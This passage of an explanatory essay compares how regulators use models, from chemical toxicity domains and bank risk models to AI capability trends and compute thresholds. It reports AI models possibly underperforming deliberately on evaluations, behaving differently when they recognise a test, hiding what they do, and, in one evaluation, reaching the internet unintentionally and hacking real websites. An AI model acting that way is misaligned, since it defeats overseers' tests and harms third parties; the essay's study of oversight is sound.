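A chemical with x = 10 has almost the lowest leverage possible, but it could still be hundreds of times more toxic than the line predicts. This could happen if the 20 original chemicals all kill fish by building up in the fish's cell membranes, while the new one has a reactive group that attacks proteins. The leverage test would not detect the different mechanism because the new chemical's x value is within the range of the original data.

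The leverage test can also miss a gap in the data. If the modeller had only ten chemicals, with x from 1 to 5 and from 16 to 20, leverage would still be lowest at 10.5, in the middle of the gap.

Checking a chemical's structure as well as the numbers catches some of these cases. Lhasa Limited, which makes toxicity software, describes a check that puts a chemical outside the domain if any of its atoms belongs to a fragment missing from the training data. The software highlights the unfamiliar part so an expert can judge whether it matters. The check would flag the reactive group if no chemical in the training data contained it.

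### What assessors do with a prediction

By 2023 regulators had learned that a valid model can still produce predictions they shouldn't accept. The OECD therefore added four checks on each prediction. The input must be correct, the chemical must be inside the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose.

If a chemical is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. The guidance allows exceptions with a good justification, for example if the experiment is physically impossible and the agency still needs a number. A written limitation can also override a numerical range. For example, if the documentation restricts a model to certain classes of organic chemicals, a chemical from another class is outside the domain even if all its measurements are within range.

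Many chemicals are near the boundary or can't be placed clearly on either side of it. For these, the assessor has to look at other evidence, such as how well the model predicted similar chemicals and whether the mechanism makes sense. She can rate the uncertainty on each point as low, medium or high and give more weight to the points that matter most. How much overall uncertainty she can accept depends on the decision.

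The guidance calls for particular caution about predictions that a chemical has *no* effect. A model that works by recognising dangerous fragments may find none because the chemical is harmless, or because the model wasn't trained on the fragment that makes it harmful. Similarly, a regulator who reads that an AI model showed no sign of a dangerous ability can't tell from that result alone whether the model lacks the ability or the tests missed it.

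This system leaves many decisions to the assessor. The OECD doesn't prescribe a single method for defining a domain, and it acknowledges in its guidance that scientists don't agree on how to measure accuracy on new chemicals. As Andrew Worth pointed out in a presentation, the standard reporting form for QSARs records how a model meets the five principles but not whether it is valid. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, left new QSAR fields out of the completeness check for companies' submissions, but said it might later make the domain field compulsory.

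Even so, an assessor can use the principles to make specific requests and to justify rejecting a prediction without proving it wrong.

### Context of use in drug decisions

Drug regulators have applied similar ideas to AI. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a seven-step framework for deciding whether an AI model is credible enough to support a decision about a drug. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, which describes what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use alongside it. The company then assesses the risk, plans tests to match that risk, carries them out, reports the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

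The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. In one FDA example, a company testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction wants to use a model to identify trial participants who don't need to stay in hospital for monitoring after a dose. If the model's output alone determines who goes home, both its influence and the possible harm are high, so the company has to test it strictly.

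If the model falls short, the framework also allows the company to bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more thoroughly, add safeguards, or change the context of use. A rule like this is useful because a regulator can respond to a weak model without banning it.

The FDA issued the framework as a draft for public comment, not for implementation, and even its final guidance documents are advice that companies don't have to follow.

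### Anthropic's thirteen conditions

In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company set out a domain of its own. It warned that its finding of very low risk did not automatically extend to later models, because even a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour. It listed 13 claims on which the argument depended, each with examples of what would undermine it. Five of them are:

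| Claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Someone has audited any model in wide use | Anthropic deploys a newly trained model for broad use |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes, or gains from earlier training equivalent to five times the compute |
| Safeguards outside the model still work | A new model scores above 60% on a test of hidden sabotage |
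| Staff can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of it in a risky setting |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude | Credible evidence emerges of an AI system with that much influence in a government that uses Claude |

Reinforcement learning is the later, score-based stage of training, and each attempt at a task is an episode.

The list has most of what a usable statement needs, and even a remedy for the first condition. Anthropic can repeat part of the audit, and it expects the new model to remain covered if the results are similar to or less worrying than those for Opus 4.6.

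The fivefold condition is the closest to a leverage test, and has some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic didn't explain why the limit should be five rather than three or ten. The condition also measures the increase from the previous deployed model that the report covers, so the number of episodes could quadruple with each of three successors, reaching 64 times that of Opus 4.6, without failing it. Another condition would probably stop such a series, because it fails once reasoning ability exceeds that of Opus 4.6 by the equivalent of three months' progress at the early-2025 pace.

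METR mostly agreed that the risk would also be low for other models within these limits, although it found significant problems in the reasoning. It asked for one more condition, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage. Anthropic had considered harm through other developers but had not made its conclusion depend on how widely they used Claude.

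Outsiders would struggle to check several of the conditions, because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of episodes or how many of its staff can see what a model does. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.1 fell within the limits Anthropic had set for an earlier report on Opus 4, but it relied on information that Anthropic had removed from the public version. A regulator who wants to enforce such conditions needs the right to see the same information.

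### What became of the list

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment dated February, repeated the list of 13 conditions. On 7 April the company published its next report, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it had released to only a small group of customers. This report replaced the conditions with a general warning that many findings could make parts of the assessment inapplicable to a future model. Anthropic added that it was "likely to redo our analysis" for training runs that could plausibly change its conclusion.

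Making a new argument for each major model is safer than extending an old one. The old argument was already becoming less reliable, and the domain written in February was out of date by April. Anthropic wrote that capabilities jumped more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to its good experience with previous models.

But an inspector can't check a promise that is only "likely" to apply, and only to training runs the developer picks. With the fivefold condition, she could at least have asked for the number of episodes and compared it with the limit. Three days later Anthropic narrowed the update's comments on future models, saying they concerned only failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview.

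Anthropic's August 2026 report took a simpler approach. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), its assessment of misalignment (harmful behaviour the developer didn't intend) covers only current models and events up to 15 July. Anthropic also acknowledged that much of its argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, and that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. Readers therefore know which claim to worry about, but not how to find out whether it is false.

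Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). One of the February conditions would have failed if a model that had passed an audit attempted an unexpected, seriously misaligned action that raised the risk of sabotage. If Anthropic had kept the list of conditions, it would have had to explain whether the incidents counted as such actions.

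### When nobody knows which variables matter

A deeper objection to all these lists is that nobody has shown what makes two uses of a general-purpose AI model similar, whereas chemists can say what makes two molecules similar. Similarity could depend on the tools the model has, the length of the task, the wording of the request, or something nobody has thought to record. If the developer has picked the wrong variables, even a precise limit is still a guess, though it looks like a safety margin.

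Anthropic's reports support the objection. As part of its case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model's training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. It admitted that it knew of no satisfactory, checkable definition of "narrow", so it gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, details of each training environment and asked it to rate the danger out of 100. No environment scored above 18. METR learned privately that the check had failed to run on 4% of the environments, although a basic review by Anthropic staff largely reassured METR. The scores may well be informative, but they are hard to treat as a boundary without a satisfactory definition of what they measure.

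The best reply is that a domain can describe what the testers tried, even if nobody knows which conditions matter. The fragment check, for example, needs a list of the fragments the software has already encountered, but it doesn't require anyone to know which ones are poisonous. Testers of an AI model likewise know which version they tested, with which tools and instructions, on what kinds of task and when, and they can treat everything else as untested.

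Dates are the easiest part to state. Anthropic (2025) gave its pilot report an evidence cutoff of 20 August 2025, about two months before completing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents used inside four large developers, covers a single month. A regulator could also add an expiry date to protect against changes that nobody thought to list.

Such a statement might read: "These tests cover version 3 of the model, working alone with a web browser and a code editor, on network attacks that would take a skilled person up to a day. They do not cover versions with further training or other tools. After either change, or after four months, the developer will repeat the tests before any wider release." An inspector could check every part without understanding how the model works.

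Customers will use a general-purpose product outside any such domain within hours of its launch, and a regulator can't demand new tests each time. The regulator would have to vary the response, as chemical assessors do, perhaps accepting monitoring for most new uses and requiring tests before any use where a mistake could be catastrophic.

It also can't guarantee that similar cases behave alike. Chemists expect similar molecules to have similar effects, with some exceptions, but a little extra training can greatly change an AI model's behaviour. Anthropic exempted an update from its audit condition only if it used less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and there was good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour. METR and Mowshowitz warn that a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Ordinary use would then be outside the domain of every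 test, so the developer would have to rely on monitoring to learn what the model does there.

Someone also has to confirm that the stated conditions were met. Anthropic believed it was testing Claude models' hacking skills in isolation from the internet. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review of old records, begun after similar trouble at OpenAI. An inspector could have checked for an internet connection before the first run.

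## Models that predict what AI systems can do

A regulator can use a stated domain to see which of today's systems a test result covers. To write a rule or plan an inspection, she also needs some idea of what next year's systems will be able to do. AI researchers have three main kinds of capability model for this: scaling laws, capability indices and time horizons. Each measures something close to, but not exactly, what she needs to know.

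### Scaling laws

Training a large AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers first train small ones and fit a curve to the results. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known curve in 2022, after training more than 400 AI models:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is not perfectly predictable.

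The team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For its own AI model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training a network with N weights on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so increasing both tenfold requires a hundred times the computation. The loss then falls to 1.81, which means the probability the network typically gives to the right token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

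Loss follows such curves closely. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from AI models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The published margins of error are less reliable. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data in 2024, estimated E at 1.82, and found the original confidence intervals far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably did fewer than 500.

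The bigger difficulty is that regulators care about specific dangerous skills, such as attacking a power grid, while loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which involves those skills. Skills can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task about 1% of the time. That rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%.

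Recent studies disagree about how far researchers can get around this. Nicholas Lourie and two colleagues at New York University reanalysed existing results in 2025 and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setting could change the pattern completely. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported that a simple curve fitted directly from training budget to accuracy, without using the loss, extrapolated well on several popular tests.

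These findings are compatible. The Apple team kept the ratio of text to weights fixed, used AI models of up to 17 billion weights, and chose tests on which small AI models already make some progress. Small AI models may make no progress on tests of a dangerous skill, and if they all score zero, researchers can't fit a curve to their scores.

The formula also covers only the first stage of training. It has no term for reinforcement learning or for how long a system works on a problem before answering, and developers now rely heavily on both to improve their products. Laws that use training compute as a trigger have the same gap.

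### One score from many tests

An AI model that scores 95% on an easy test may be weaker than one that scores 40% on a hard test. Examination boards have the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers, and one solution is a method called item response theory. The research group Epoch AI used it to build a mathematics index. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly is

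P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong AI models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the results at once. Two AI models need not have taken the same tests, as long as others took both.

With a set to 1, an easy question and a hard one give these success rates:

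| Ability (θ) | Easy question (b = 0) | Hard question (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

The easy question separates the two weakest AI models but barely separates the two strongest. Researchers call a test *saturated* when the best AI models get nearly everything right. If all the tests are saturated, an ability score of 8 fits a top model's results about as well as a score of 5, so the results no longer put a reliable upper limit on its ability.

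The numbers on the scale are also arbitrary. Epoch AI rescaled its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match its broader Epoch Capabilities Index. That doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has a proper unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. In the formula above, an extra point of θ always multiplies the odds of a right answer to a given question by the same amount, but nobody knows how much more work or damage that point represents. Lewis's objection hardly affects rankings of models, but it seriously weakens claims that progress has doubled.

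In a study of the pace of AI progress, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress on three of the measures sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress among these models was roughly two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so the team couldn't settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, from a test that allows five attempts at writing working code with no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

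The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. A computer can mark such work automatically, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning, so developers can easily improve the skills that the index measures.

Two AI models can therefore have the same index score and still differ a great deal at ordinary work. If an employer asked both for a research report, one report might be sound and the other full of weak arguments, and the employer might not be able to predict this from the models' scores on programming and mathematics. A rule that treated equal index scores as equal ability would not account for a difference that users could easily see.

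### The time horizon

METR measures ability in a unit that is easier to grasp, the time a task takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of software and AI research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. An AI model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't describe how long the AI model itself can keep working.

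To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that can be written as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. This is the same curve as in the mathematics index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

For example, suppose k is 1 and the horizon is one hour. The AI model then completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 10% of nine-hour tasks. If its user needs 99% reliability, she can only give it tasks that take a person 36 seconds or less. A model with a one-hour horizon is therefore much less useful to someone who needs dependable work than to someone who needs a single success.

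The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public AI models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

The change in doubling time sounds modest, but its effect compounds:

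7 months: 2^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.3 times a year

3.6 months: 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10 times a year

If the horizon starts at 27 hours, after a year it reaches about 89 hours (a little over two working weeks) on the slower trend and about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) on the faster one. A regulator who wants new safeguards in place before AI models can handle a month's work (160 hours) has 18 months on the slower trend and nine on the faster one.

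### How far to trust the trend

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though some of these times come from only a few people or are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

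A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so on the current trend it would shift the date at which AI models reach a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time could also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

The form of the curve is also open to doubt. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A fairly small improvement could therefore raise an AI model's horizon from three minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to five hours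 takes a much larger one. That flat stretch may explain some of the rapid growth in the trend's earlier years. METR's assumption held up fairly well outside that range, so this problem casts less doubt on the recent growth.

A trend line also doesn't explain why AI models are improving. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster pace to developers spending much more on reinforcement learning, which can grow very quickly only while it is a small share of total spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the argument is sensible, and it relies on information about spending that the trend line doesn't include.

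### Running out of tasks

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks the new set was nearly saturated as well. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. With so few failures left, there was little evidence of where its limit lay.

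Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work, not counting the tests of AI models.

New tasks also make old predictions hard to score. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. By March she thought this was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, within her first range, but METR measured it on harder tasks than the ones she had in mind. On the old tasks, the same AI models might well have passed 100 hours. The interval scores that worked for Covid deaths require everyone to count the same thing each month.

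Even a perfect set of long software tasks would leave out much of what people do at work. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check. Most jobs involve colleagues, unclear goals and results that nobody can judge for months.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses may not last.

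Earlier evidence shows the same gap. In early 2025, when horizons were already growing quickly, METR ran a controlled trial in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers working on their own projects. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer tools sped people up. METR couldn't say by how much, because some programmers refused to take part or held back the work they expected AI to help with most. The report also links to a METR finding that software maintainers would reject many code changes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests.

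### Is Anthropic speeding up?

The most important use of a capability index so far is METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic is improving its AI models. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. They compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

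METR estimated that Anthropic's new rate of model improvement was 1.9 times the old one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included AI models from every developer.

The interval reflects noise in the scores under one method of analysis. The wider spread reflects choices that METR could reasonably have made differently, and its lower end would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggested two possible reasons why the figure across all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, exaggerating its later growth, or its AI models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Drawing on more than the index, METR judged overall that the rate had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't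 have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Lewis's objection also applies here. The figure of 1.9 is a ratio between points gained recently, near the top of the scale, and points gained earlier, lower down. The real acceleration is smaller than 1.9 if a point near the top represents less practical improvement than one lower down, and larger if it represents more.

Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because it includes unreleased AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also had stronger evidence than the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, which leaves the public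 with METR's conclusion and one of its weaker arguments.

Others have since built on the number. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working. Some progress comes from more computing power, so she reasoned that for overall progress to double in speed, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to researchers must be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out, she arrived at a boost of about ten times.

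Cotra calls this very uncertain, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12. But squaring is right only if researchers and experiments matter equally. If researchers contributed only a third, she would have to cube the two or three instead, which gives eight to 27 before allowing for harder ideas. METR measured a speedup closer to two, which officials should know if they hear that AI has made researchers ten times faster.

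### What a regulator can do with them

These models are good enough for *triage*, deciding which systems to examine first. Suppose an agency can study five of the 40 AI systems released in a quarter. It can sensibly choose most of them by index score or time horizon, because the ranking only has to be roughly right and the agency can correct a mistake the next quarter. It should treat close scores as ties, since the tests cover mostly programming and mathematics. It should also pick one or two systems from lower down the list to learn what the ranking misses.

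They can also help the agency decide when to hold reviews. Annual reviews made some sense when horizons grew about threefold a year, but they make less sense now that horizons grow tenfold. The agency could instead order a review whenever the longest horizon has doubled since the last review. An error that makes every horizon 2.3 times too long wouldn't affect this rule, because the rule depends only on the ratio between horizons. When METR replaces its tasks, though, someone has to run the older AI models on the new tasks, or the agency won't know whether a change in horizons comes from the AI models or the tasks.

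None of these models can rule out a specific danger. Suppose an attack on a power grid would take a skilled team 243 hours of work, nine times the current horizon of 27 hours. With k at 1, the AI model would succeed 10% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. They probably wouldn't be independent, since an AI model tends to fail repeatedly in the same place, but a regulator could hardly rely on that. The AI model might also be much better at hacking than at the average task in METR's set, and a regulator couldn't tell that from its horizon.

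A low score can also be misleading because, as METR warns in its progress report, capable AI models may deliberately underperform on evaluations. METR is developing ways to detect this. High scores are better evidence than low ones because a model can hide a skill but can't produce a difficult proof or a working program that is beyond its ability.

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over ten working days. It stated that it was gathering evidence about AI research ability and was not checking whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold. A regulator who needs to know whether Opus 5.5 could help someone attack a power grid would have to commission a test of that ability, with the tools and number of attempts a real attacker would have.

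## Legal duties and company thresholds triggered by a model's output

A *model-based rule* imposes a duty that begins or grows when a model's output changes. For example, an agency might order a review whenever the longest time horizon doubles. To write such a rule, a regulator picks a measurable quantity to stand in for the risk, sets a threshold, and attaches a duty to crossing it. Some rules have no threshold and instead scale the duty with the quantity, as US climate rules did with the social cost of carbon.

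Threshold rules commit people to a response in advance. A minister who has to close shops at a stated case rate can't wait another week because an election is near, and a shopkeeper can look up the rate and plan. But the measured quantity may be a poor guide to the risk from the start, or become one as conditions change. The company that has to obey the rule may also do the measuring, and any threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it.

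### Germany's emergency brake

In early March 2021 Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's 16 states agreed to bring back restrictions wherever new Covid cases passed 100 per 100,000 people in a week. Within weeks much of the country had passed that threshold. Several states gave reasons for not bringing them back, and Brandenburg set its own threshold at 200.

In April the federal parliament wrote the trigger into law. If a district's rate exceeded 100 on three days in a row, a curfew from 10 pm and limits on shops and private meetings took effect there two days later. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person. The restrictions ended once the rate had stayed below the threshold for five working days, and the law expired on 30 June.

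Local health offices counted the cases, so the shops and restaurants that stood to lose had no part in the measurement. The case rate was a less reliable measure, because it includes only the infections that tests find. If infections hold steady but better testing finds 50% of them instead of 40%, the rate rises from 90 to about 112, so a district could have to close its schools because it tested its pupils more thoroughly.

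Chance also matters in small districts. A town of 35,000 people crosses the threshold at 35 cases a week, and a count of that size varies randomly by about √35, or six cases. Waiting for three days in a row reduces the effect of chance less than it seems, because each day's rate covers the previous seven days, so three consecutive rates share five days of cases.

National case numbers began to fall in late April, almost as soon as the law took effect. Statisticians at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich found that R had already dropped below 1 by then. This timing makes it hard to credit the restrictions with the turning point, but it doesn't show that they were useless, because people may have become more careful when they saw the law coming. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law that November and accepted the case rate as a reasonable early warning.

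In September 2021 parliament replaced the case rate with hospital admissions as the main indicator. If eight in 100 cases needed a hospital bed before most people were vaccinated, and three in 100 did afterwards, a case rate of 267 would lead to as many admissions as a rate of 100 once did. Admissions were a better guide to the strain on hospitals, but clinics reported them late, so the first published figures were well below the final ones just as the autumn wave was rising.

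### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators have gone further and let the regulated company supply the model. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Under the Basel II rules, which German banks began to apply in 2007, a bank could calculate how much capital it needed using its own risk models, once a supervisor had approved them.

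Under the standard approach, a €1 million loan to a company without a credit rating requires €80,000 of capital. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year and puts it into a formula that regulators provide. For a loan with 2.5 years to run, on which the bank would lose 45% in a default, the formula gives:

| Estimated chance of default | Capital for a €1 million loan |
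|---|---|
| 0.5% | €55,700 |
| 1% | €73,900 |
| 2% | €91,900 |

A bank that reports 1% when the truth is 2% saves €18,000 of capital, about a fifth.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2022) used loan records from Germany to test whether banks did this. The banks had moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still waiting to move. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups.

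Banks reported lower chances of default on the loans that had already moved, but those borrowers defaulted more often. The estimates fell short of actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The financial crisis can't easily explain the gap, because it hit both groups of loans. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they described as safer, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than reported. Large banks gained most, because they could afford to build the models and used the capital they saved to expand, taking business from smaller banks.

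A bank's modeller has to make dozens of defensible choices, and if she takes the cheaper option each time, the total will be too low even if nobody lies. Supervisors had approved the models without noticing this problem.

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on a remedy called the *output floor*. When a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other holdings, scaled by risk) with its own models, the total can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €55 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

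The floor limits what a bank can gain by understating risk, and supervisors don't have to prove that it did. But it raises costs for banks whose loans really are safe. A bank that has reached the floor also has less reason to improve its model, since a better estimate won't change what it is required to hold.

### Counting operations

AI laws mostly use a simpler quantity, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For the first stage of training, this is about 6 × weights × training tokens, as in the scaling laws. For each token, the network does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. The training program then does about four more to calculate how to adjust that weight.

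Two AI models that Meta released in 2024 show where the legal lines fall. One had 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, and the other had 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

| Law | Line | Smaller AI model | Larger AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 63% of the line | 3.8 times the line |
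| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 6% of the line | 38% of the line |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 6% of the line | 38% of the line |

In the EU, a general-purpose AI model above the training-compute threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the act takes effect in January 2027. A developer whose largest model used as much training compute as Meta's larger one would therefore have extra duties in the EU but none under either state law.

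Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) for basing thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can calculate the amount before training starts, at almost no cost, and reducing it usually makes the model less capable.

Outsiders can also check how much computation a developer used for training. Meta reported that training the larger model took about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do 989 trillion operations a second at full speed, which would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips in a large training run typically run at a third to two-fifths of full speed, and at 35% the total is 3.8 × 10²⁵, the same as the formula gives. An inspector with the electricity or cloud-computing bill could catch a developer who reported only a tenth of the actual total.

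Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter to pick out AI models for closer examination. They don't think regulators should use it to decide which safeguards a developer needs.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too weak and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. In one of her examples, the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, an AI model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training the small Llama took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

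They disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker's examples show that compute is a poor way to rank AI models from different years, which is a serious objection to a permanent compute threshold. A filter can still be useful despite some bad rankings, because an agency that examines a harmless model loses only a few weeks. The more serious mistake is failing to examine a dangerous model, and that has become more likely since 2024.

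### Cheaper ways to get the same ability

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying network on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active per token, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Much of the gain in reasoning came from reinforcement learning, which added relatively little compute. Later that year Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5.

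California and the EU both count reinforcement learning towards the total training compute. They count every operation equally, although one used for reinforcement learning may add far more ability than one used for predicting text. The shortcut of assuming six operations per weight for each token is also inaccurate here, because much of this stage consists of the AI model producing attempts, which takes only about two. An inspector therefore needs the developer's logs to calculate the total.

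*Distillation* takes even less compute. A developer has a strong AI model generate answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. DeepSeek trained models this way on about 800,000 examples, including one with 32 billion weights. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, a single training pass for that model took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

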